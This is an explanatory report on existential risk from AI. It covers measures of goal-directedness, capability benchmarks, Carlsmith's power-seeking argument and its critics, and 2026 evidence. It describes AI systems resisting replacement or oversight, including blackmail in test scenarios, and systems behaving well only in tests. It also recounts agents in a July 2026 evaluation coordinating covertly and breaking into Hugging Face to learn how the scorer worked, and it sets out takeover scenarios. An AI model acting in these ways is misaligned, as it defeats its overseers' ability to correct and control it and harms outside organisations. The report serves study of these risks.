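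Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, and picks the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. The best-fitting policy also picks it 90% of the time, while random guessing gives each action a probability of 0.5. The score per decision is:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Random choice would score 0, and perfect pursuit of the goal would score ln 2, or about 0.69. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. Going from 80% to 90% nearly doubles the score.

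A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

#### When the goal is unknown

Often the observer does not know what the system might be aiming for. In that case, the method calculates the score for a class of possible goals and takes the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, both versions of the score fell towards zero.

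The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because more policies could now do well and success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent whose goal was only those squares. The goal inferred from its behaviour was therefore narrower than the one its designers had set.

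A similar ambiguity affects goals that are useful for reaching other goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, a system with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow, so researchers can find evidence of a goal without waiting a week. But they cannot tell from the score alone whether a system pursues an intermediate state, such as control of a server, for its own sake.

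#### What a chess engine's score would mean

A chess engine could score very high on the goal of winning. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so an engine that chose among thirty legal moves on each of forty turns could in principle reach about 136 nats, nearly 200 times the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A high score means that the goal of winning predicts the engine's moves well, but it does not make the engine dangerous, because the engine, like AlphaGo, would still lack strategic awareness.

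A low score does not show that a system lacks goals, because the system might be strongly directed at a goal that the researcher didn't test. A high score can also be uninformative. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as taking the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The researcher has to choose some effect of the text, such as whether the reader hands over a password.

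Calculating the score also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which is easy in a grid world but hard in a company. In complicated settings, the calculation may take too much computation.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their examples depend on oddities in the definitions. If there is no cheese in the maze, a wandering mouse does as well at getting cheese as any mouse could. MacDermott and colleagues give such a mouse a score of zero because it cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, but this seems a minor objection if the score is read as a measure of evidence of goal pursuit.

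Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. An AI agent that finishes its work on time may want only to finish the work, or also to keep its access to the company's servers. These goals lead to the same behaviour until they conflict, and safety researchers care most about what happens then. More experiments can distinguish between particular goals, but there are endlessly many possible goals.

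Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that causal models of a single agent leave out the influence of other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. This matters for strategic planners, which would have to account for people trying to stop them. They conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues could accept most of this, since they never claimed their answer was independent of the observer. A relative measure can still help predict what a system will do, but it cannot prove that the system has no dangerous goals.

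### Experiments on language models

A language model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have the ability and not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as a fraction:

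$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give a height of 15 centimetres, and the model's full abilities would give 17. If the model reaches 16, its score is 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

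The experiment used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In one task it had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In another, the heights were known and it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added the building itself, with random disruptions and distracting extracts from Wikipedia, and a fourth combined everything. To estimate what a model could achieve if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each step separately, then simulated a model that performed every step of the larger task as well as it had in those tests. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

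Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and usually built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest and came close to using their full abilities.

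Goal-directedness was also distinct from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and that order largely matched their persistence in a separate test, in which a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its abilities.

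This is decent evidence that how hard a model tries is a fairly stable trait. But the models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The study also measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt, so no score would reveal a hidden goal of gaining power. A low score might mean that a model has weak goals, or that training gave it a competing goal, such as keeping its answers short.

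#### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. On the smallest grids, 7 by 7 squares, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on grids of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

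In another test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model was partly following a habit from its training data. An observer who saw only the detours might have concluded instead that its goal was to collect keys, which is the kind of mistake the causal test tries to prevent.

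The researchers trained small programs called probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The maps were blurry, but they usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures of goal pursuit may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

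The probes could also predict some of the model's future moves. Just before the model acted, they predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They were much less accurate on longer sequences. For example, before the model had written any reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves exactly only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

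A probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried altering the internal activity directly, but simple alterations did not reliably change what the model did. So the evidence that the model represents a map and a rough plan is better than the evidence that the map and plan cause its moves. Carlsmith's definition of planning requires the plan to affect behaviour. The small grid also contains nothing about power.

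*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a related test for beliefs. Researchers would ask a model many questions about a situation with one unknown fact, such as whether a patient is ill. If the model acts as though it has a belief about that fact, a single number for how likely it considers the fact should roughly predict all of its answers. Such tests might eventually help measure strategic awareness, since a system that plans to gain power needs fairly consistent beliefs about who has it.

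#### Goals under pressure

Other experiments use tasks closer to the work that companies want from AI agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents must maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent agents kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. How firmly an agent holds a goal may therefore depend on the text it is given as well as on its training. The paper also notes that firmer goals have a drawback, since an agent's inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits how much it can deceive or manipulate.

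Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied whether agents break rules when doing so would help with an ordinary office or computing task. They varied one condition at a time, including whether the rules allowed a shortcut and whether the task could be finished legitimately. Agents seldom took the shortcut, but did so more often when nothing else would work. This design gives better evidence about tendencies than an experiment that tells a model to succeed at all costs, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to know why a model took a shortcut, and say that it need not have been planning against human interests.

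### Measuring breadth

None of these experiments measures generality, because a program that navigates grids perfectly may be unable to do anything else. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a table that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do.

| Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
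| **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly | None |
| **Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| **Superhuman:** better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

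A separate scale rates autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works by itself. More capable systems can act more autonomously, but people still decide how much autonomy to allow. A narrow tool in this report's sense belongs in the narrow column at expert level or above, with low autonomy. The grid cannot identify strategic planners, because a general system with superhuman abilities might or might not pursue goals. The ratings in the right-hand column are also three years old, and current models probably belong higher.

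Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed a more detailed measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They compare a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so their abilities were more uneven than the totals suggest.

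Because the ten areas have equal weight, the total score is a convenient measure of breadth but a poor measure of danger. A program that designs viruses would score close to zero, however much harm someone could do with it. Hacking and political strategy are not among the ten areas either, though both draw on abilities from several of those areas.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum that goes much further, on which artificial superintelligence is more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. Two systems that both score 100% could therefore differ enormously in ability, and Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability depends on that difference.

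### Time horizons

A general system may still be unable to finish a long job. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of job these models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time each task takes people. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

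METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with the time horizon doubling about every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The latest measurement therefore shows that agents can do some very long tasks, but it offers little evidence about whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

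A 16-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. The agent may finish much sooner, but failing half the time would be unacceptable in many jobs. In Carlsmith's list of prerequisites, "time horizon" instead means how far into the future a system's goals extend. An agent could complete a two-day programming task and have no preference about anything that happens afterwards.

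Success on separate tasks also does not guarantee that an agent will stay coherent over a very long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it stops acting coherently and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear link to how full the model's working memory is. A system with this weakness could begin a long plan to gain power but might well fail to finish it.

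METR chooses the task and records whether the agent completes it, so its measure does not reveal the agent's motives. An agent that cared only about the task could get the same result as one that was behaving well to gain its developers' trust. The measure does not test strategic awareness either, since an agent can fix a large program without considering who controls the computers the agent runs on. To learn about motives or strategic awareness, researchers would have to change the agent's situation. They might leave an administrator's password where the agent could find it and vary whether using it would help with the task.

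## How a strategic planner could cause an existential catastrophe

A strategic planner would not have to hate people, or value power for its own sake, to cause an existential catastrophe. The usual account has five steps:

1. The system ends up with an objective that its developers did not intend.
2. Power would help it to achieve that objective.
3. The system recognises this and tries to gain or keep power.
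4. People fail to notice in time, or they notice and cannot stop it.
5. People permanently lose control over their future.

The account fails if any of these steps does not happen. Carlsmith's 2021 report examines each step and assigns probabilities to the underlying premises.

### From a faulty objective to a loss of control

Developers can seldom write down everything they want, so they train systems on a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with what they want. A system can do well on the proxy while failing at the intended task. Carlsmith cites a case in which developers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another case, people rated a system's attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping. These faults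 are easy to fix in weak systems. Carlsmith expects them to be harder to predict in systems that find strategies people would not think of, though this ability is also what makes such systems useful.

Even a perfect measure might not be enough. Machine learning searches for a system that scores well, and the system it finds may have some other objective that happened to produce good scores during training. Evolution, for example, selected creatures that passed on their genes, but people who use contraception are not aiming at that. A system can also understand what its developers want without pursuing it, just as a con artist understands what his victim wants.

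Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that systems with very different objectives will tend to seek power, because power is useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its developers want it to supply towns A and B, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could do serious harm in town B without threatening humanity's future. But suppose the system is also a strategic planner. It could work out that extra computing power would help it keep town A supplied, and that the engineers will stop it if they regain control of the grid. It would then have reason to hack into other computers and obstruct the engineers, although neither is part of its objective. A system that wrongly favoured town B would have the same reasons to seek power.

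Bostrom lists goals that would help with most objectives, including staying in existence, keeping the same objectives, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A 2019 OpenAI experiment produced a simple version of resource acquisition. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarded only for seeing the other team or staying out of sight. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. This is weak evidence about strategic planners, because it is unclear how much these agents planned and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking control of objects.

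Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Training might produce a grid system that wrongly favours town A but never considers gaining power, perhaps because its developers penalised every such attempt they saw. He thinks this would be great news but might be hard to achieve, because the system would know that extra computing power would help and would have to ignore this whenever it made a plan.

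#### Why correction might fail

Engineers normally find faults by testing, but a planner that could achieve more after its release has a reason to behave well in tests. Carlsmith describes a crude version of this problem that arose with simulated organisms. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from reproducing too fast, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then made the test harder to recognise, and they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass. The organisms evolved this behaviour through selection alone, but a strategic planner might work out the same trick by reasoning.

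Weaker systems will probably make clumsy attempts to gain power first. Carlsmith calls these warning shots, and thinks they would be valuable but might not be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so developers may see fewer attempts and conclude they have solved the problem. Even if everyone knows the problem is unsolved, some developers may continue because they expect large profits or fear falling behind.

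A system that seeks power may still fail to gain much. Hacking would require getting past the defences in use at the time, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and developing new technology often requires slow physical experiments. A system that outperforms the best individual people may not outperform large organisations with their own AI systems. Carlsmith therefore thinks people might well contain a series of increasingly serious failures, and tighten laws and safety standards after each one.

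In the last step, people could lose their influence to a single AI system or to many that compete and cooperate with each other, just as chimpanzees have little control over their future even though no single human rules the planet. This could happen without much violence. A system could gain most of its power by selling valuable goods and services, or people might decide that taking back power AI systems had already gained would mean giving up too much. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which people share power with such systems, but doubts that these arrangements would be stable if the systems had long-term goals and could keep gaining power.

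### Do only planners resist correction?

Carlsmith singles out planners because most damage from technology is passive, whereas a planner might work against the people trying to repair the damage. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain such a system before the harm became existential.

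This reasoning works well for crashed planes and melted-down reactors, but less well for harm that spreads by itself. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses are closer analogies to a planner, though they lack its intelligence. But an engineered virus would not need intelligence if it spread faster than people could develop a vaccine.

It also works less well when people defend the cause of the harm, as companies that profit from carbon emissions do. Carlsmith himself uses climate change as a warning. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. An AI system with no objectives could likewise be hard to remove if enough companies depended on it.

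Some planners would have little reason to resist correction. If the grid system's objective covered only the current storm, the system would gain nothing by fighting engineers who arrived the next morning. Not every planner will resist correction, then, and systems that are not planners can also resist it. The special danger of a capable planner is that it could foresee a particular correction and prepare for it without human help. This is a good reason to expect unintended failures to be hardest to contain when a planner causes them. It does not make planners more dangerous than people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, since people can also hide, plan and fight back.

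### What the scenario assumes about deployment

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains real influence, even if it only gives advice that people follow. The scenario depends on five deployment assumptions:

- **Permission to act.** People give the system control of something important, or routinely do what it recommends. A system could also break out of a test environment and gain influence that nobody gave it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.
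- **Access to resources.** The system can obtain computing power, money, equipment or human labour. This gets easier as companies automate more factories, laboratories and vehicles, because an AI system can control machines more easily than it can control workers.
- **Many copies.** Copies of one system may coordinate and share information better than a group of people could. If they share a faulty objective, they may also fail in the same circumstances.
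- **Weak or late oversight.** A laboratory that catches a system opening a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down. It is much harder to remove a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.
- **Competition that rewards early release.** Safety work takes time, so a developer may do less of it to stay ahead. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their own safety work.

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid releasing unsafe products. They would struggle to sell cleaning robots that killed people's cats, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, besides cancelled orders. He thinks developers will not deliberately release systems that obviously misbehave. He is more worried about systems that perform extremely well in tests and are then used in situations the tests did not cover.

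He compares these systems to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much more intelligent than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The scientists know that the chimpanzees would take power if they could get more of these rewards that way. But if a pandemic broke out, there would be enormous pressure to let them help, and companies and armies that refused to use them would lose to those that did.

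The analogy helps explain careless deployment, but it doesn't show how common it would be. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't necessarily abandon safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability keep standards up. Whether competition leads to the early release of dangerous planners therefore depends partly on what governments do.

### Six premises and their probabilities

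Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic planners. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
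| 3. It is much harder to build planners that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build planners that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed planners seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
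| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate for the third premise is low partly because a planner only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. He expects it to be very difficult to build a planner that would never seek power, whatever the situation, but he thinks developers might achieve the more limited goal by training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe. The fifth premise is also far from certain, because $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might recover from that much damage and fix the problem.

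In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Greater confidence that planners will be built could explain most of the increase but probably not all of it, because even if the first two premises were certain, his earlier estimates for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, unless he was adding some risk from scenarios the six premises don't cover.

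#### If the incentives are weaker

If the probability of strong incentives to build planners were 40% instead of 80%, the product would fall by half:

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6%

This probably exaggerates the difference, because the calculation leaves out all the risk in worlds where the incentives are weak. Someone might build a dangerous planner out of scientific curiosity, for example. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument with no premise about incentives. He lowers the estimate for the third premise from 40% to 35% and combines the last three premises into one with a probability of 20%. The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.55%.

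His 35% is an average over worlds with strong and weak incentives. It implies a probability of about 15% for the third premise in worlds where incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. Halving the probability of strong incentives to 40% would lower the average to 25% and the product to 3.25%, reducing the risk by less than a third. The true reduction may be larger, because this calculation leaves the last figure at 20%, and fewer planners would probably be easier to contain.

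#### How much weight the numbers can bear

Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable. Using pessimistic and optimistic figures for each premise, he got overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He adds that most of the people he talks to about these issues are worried about them, which may bias him.

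Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make a conclusion look too unlikely. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. They may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. For instance, by the time planners have caused $1 trillion of damage, attempts to control them have already failed repeatedly, which should make further failure seem more likely. Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. The table is more useful for finding where people disagree than for choosing a single probability.

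### Objections to the power-seeking argument

#### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems do little to support the case for existential risk. He separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will therefore seek power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that they will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed.

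Thorstad explains the gaps between these claims with an example about money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI agent might also have several goals, and some might count against taking power.

One of the best-known theorems, by Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns agents that receive rewards for being in different states. It defines the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

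$$\mathrm{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*<sub>R</sub>(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from there by making the best possible choices. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E<sub>R</sub> is an average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because power concerns the future, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

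Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or walk through a doorway. The doorway leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either forever. The doorway has a reward of 0, while shutdown and the two states beyond the doorway have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order. The power of the shutdown state is 2, the average reward. The power of the doorway is about 2.67, because from there the agent can choose the better of two states. A patient agent would go through the doorway in four of the six possible orders. If there were 99 states beyond the doorway, shutdown would be the best choice in only 1% of orders. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result, and suggest that capable agents would therefore tend to avoid shutdown and accumulate resources.

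Thorstad objects that the result depends on counting shutdown as a single state. He imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had three final states in the small example above, it would contain the best state in three-fifths of the possible orders, and most agents would choose to go there. A sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, but then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. If counting states does predict its behaviour, developers could make it safe by teaching it about Dreamland.

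He also objects that developers do not choose rewards at random. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these actions would rank a bad one highest, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to attack her. An earlier model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), has a similar weakness. Its agent takes resources from regions of the universe that it values less and uses them in regions that it values more. This is dangerous if the agent gives little weight to the region where people live, but the model gives no reason to expect developers to build such an agent.

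The best reply is that the case for concern does not depend on random rewards. Carlsmith argues that developers who want a safe system may still fail to build one because they rely on imperfect proxies and do not directly control what training produces. He then asks what a planner with the resulting objective would do. Thorstad's conclusion covers only the theorems, and he says that less formal arguments like Carlsmith's might better support the concern.

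Thorstad is right that the theorems should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk by much. His three claims also help locate the weak point in the informal argument. The grid example shows why a system might seek more computers, but not why it would go as far as disempowering humanity to get them. That depends on what else the system values and how easily it could succeed.

#### People do not always seek power

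Another objection is that people are intelligent planners, yet most do not spend their lives trying to gain power. Carlsmith replies that this is largely because power is hard to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system that could gain power that easily might do so even if its objectives were not especially greedy.

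This reply explains well why people's modest ambitions are not very reassuring. But Thorstad's bank robbery is a better comparison with a takeover than crossing the street, which does not hurt anyone, and many people would refuse to rob a bank however easy it was. Carlsmith accepts that moral constraints account for some human restraint, so the reply works only for AI systems that lack such constraints or hold them weakly.

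According to the argument from instrumental convergence, if power helps with an objective, a planner has a reason to seek it, whatever process created the planner. The argument therefore applies even if, as some critics say, people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems will not share this history. A stronger version of the objection is that developers can train AI systems not to seek power, whereas evolution involved no deliberate effort to remove people's desire for it. This possibility is one reason for Carlsmith's low estimate of the third premise.

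#### Are planners worth building?

The second premise could also be wrong. Carlsmith notes that many valuable tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, do not seem to require planning or strategic awareness. Factories benefit from specialisation, and AI systems may too. Planners might also be unattractive because they are dangerous or might have moral claims of their own. If collections of narrower systems could do most of the work, planners might never become very important.

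His main reply is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for many of the tasks people want to automate. They might also appear as unintended by-products of training a system to do complicated work. On the other side, he noted in 2021 that existing systems mostly lacked one or both properties. This is out of date now that companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, but his warning about guessing which abilities a task requires still applies.

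### Evidence from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control, which are ability, tendency and deployment. They are a good way to assess newer evidence. An experiment on AI models provides evidence mainly about tendency, while an incident at OpenAI in July provides some evidence about all three.

#### How models respond to replacement and oversight

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained models to follow different sets of principles and compared how they reacted to human control. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. One constitution described a virtuous agent with honesty, justice, dignity and projects of its own. Another described a subordinate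 agent that accepts human authority and the role people give it. A third contained general instructions to be helpful and harmless.

The simplest test measured whether models would endorse 779 statements, such as a claim that the best way to achieve their goals is to obtain as much power as possible. Before constitutional training, a version of the small model Mistral-7B gave the risky answer 64.7% of the time. After training, the virtuous models gave risky answers significantly more often than the other models, and the subordinate models gave the fewest.

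The researchers then tested how larger models behaved. In 240 scenarios, a model worked as an assistant at a fictional organisation and read staff emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it with a better model, require approval for its actions, change its goals or remove some of its tools. Another AI model judged whether the assistant acted against the decision. In another 50 scenarios, a user pressed the model over several turns to give up something, such as computing power or its freedom to act without approval. Virtuous models resisted significantly more than subordinate ones in both tests.

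Because the researchers varied the constitution deliberately, their results are good evidence that training can make a model more or less likely to resist correction, but poor evidence about how often resistance would be dangerous. The score for the email scenarios counts blackmail as acting against the decision, but it also counts arguing and asking for reconsideration, which need not be dangerous. The scenarios are also fictional, and the models had special training, so the results can't be used to estimate how often commercial models would resist.

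Thorstad complains that the theorems leave out morality, but an AI system with good values might be less willing to harm people and more willing to resist a decision it considers unjustified. Del Pinal and colleagues stress that their measure concerns a model's autonomy and potential to control people, and does not show that the model has harmful goals. They also found that subordinate models were more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. Training a system to accept correction may therefore increase the risk of misuse.

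#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

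The incident met several conditions of the scenario. The agents were able to break into an outside organisation, worked together in large numbers, and acted in a way that OpenAI had not intended. If METR is right about the motive, they sought access to another organisation's systems because it would help with something else, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. The incident also fits Carlsmith's idea of unintentional deployment, since the agents affected the outside world during a test rather than after a release.

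Other conditions were missing. The agents' interest in the scorer was narrow, and METR's account of their motive does not suggest that they wanted lasting power over people. They were also being tested on their cyber abilities, which presumably encouraged them to look for ways into computer systems, so the incident is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The damage was far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and people did not permanently lose control.

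However, OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were probably responsible. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify the agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI then moved to contain them. Agents with longer-term aims could have used that week to copy themselves elsewhere or hide what they had done.

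## How narrow tools could contribute to an existential catastrophe

A narrow tool makes no plans, so it would not try to hide, and it leaves the next decision to a person. It could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe only if people used it maliciously or carelessly. Usually, some other technology, such as an engineered virus, would also have to do the actual damage.

### The catastrophic tools argument

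Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out this route in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024). Their argument has three premises:

1. Some technologies other than AI would pose a risk to humanity if people developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of these technologies.
3. AI will greatly widen access to them.

They conclude that AI development poses an existential risk.

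For the first premise, AI Impacts gives engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, as examples. If people can already name a few such technologies, there are probably others that nobody has foreseen. This seems right, but "a risk to humanity" is vague. Most people would apply it to a weapon that could kill ten million people, but the conclusion follows only if the technology could cause extinction or an equally permanent loss. In a shorter version of the argument, AI Impacts mentions the objection that technologies this destructive may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

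Faster research is not obviously bad either. If AI brought forward both an engineered virus and its vaccine by ten years, people would face much the same danger at an earlier date. AI Impacts holds that risks are more threatening if they come sooner, presumably because laws and institutions do not speed up along with the research. But it also gives the counterargument that AI should speed up the work that reduces such risks. The premise therefore needs to be that AI speeds up threats more than defences. In biology, attackers may gain more, because AI speeds up design much more than it speeds up clinical trials or the manufacture of billions of vaccine doses. But some defences, such as better ventilation, work against many viruses and can be put in place before an attack.

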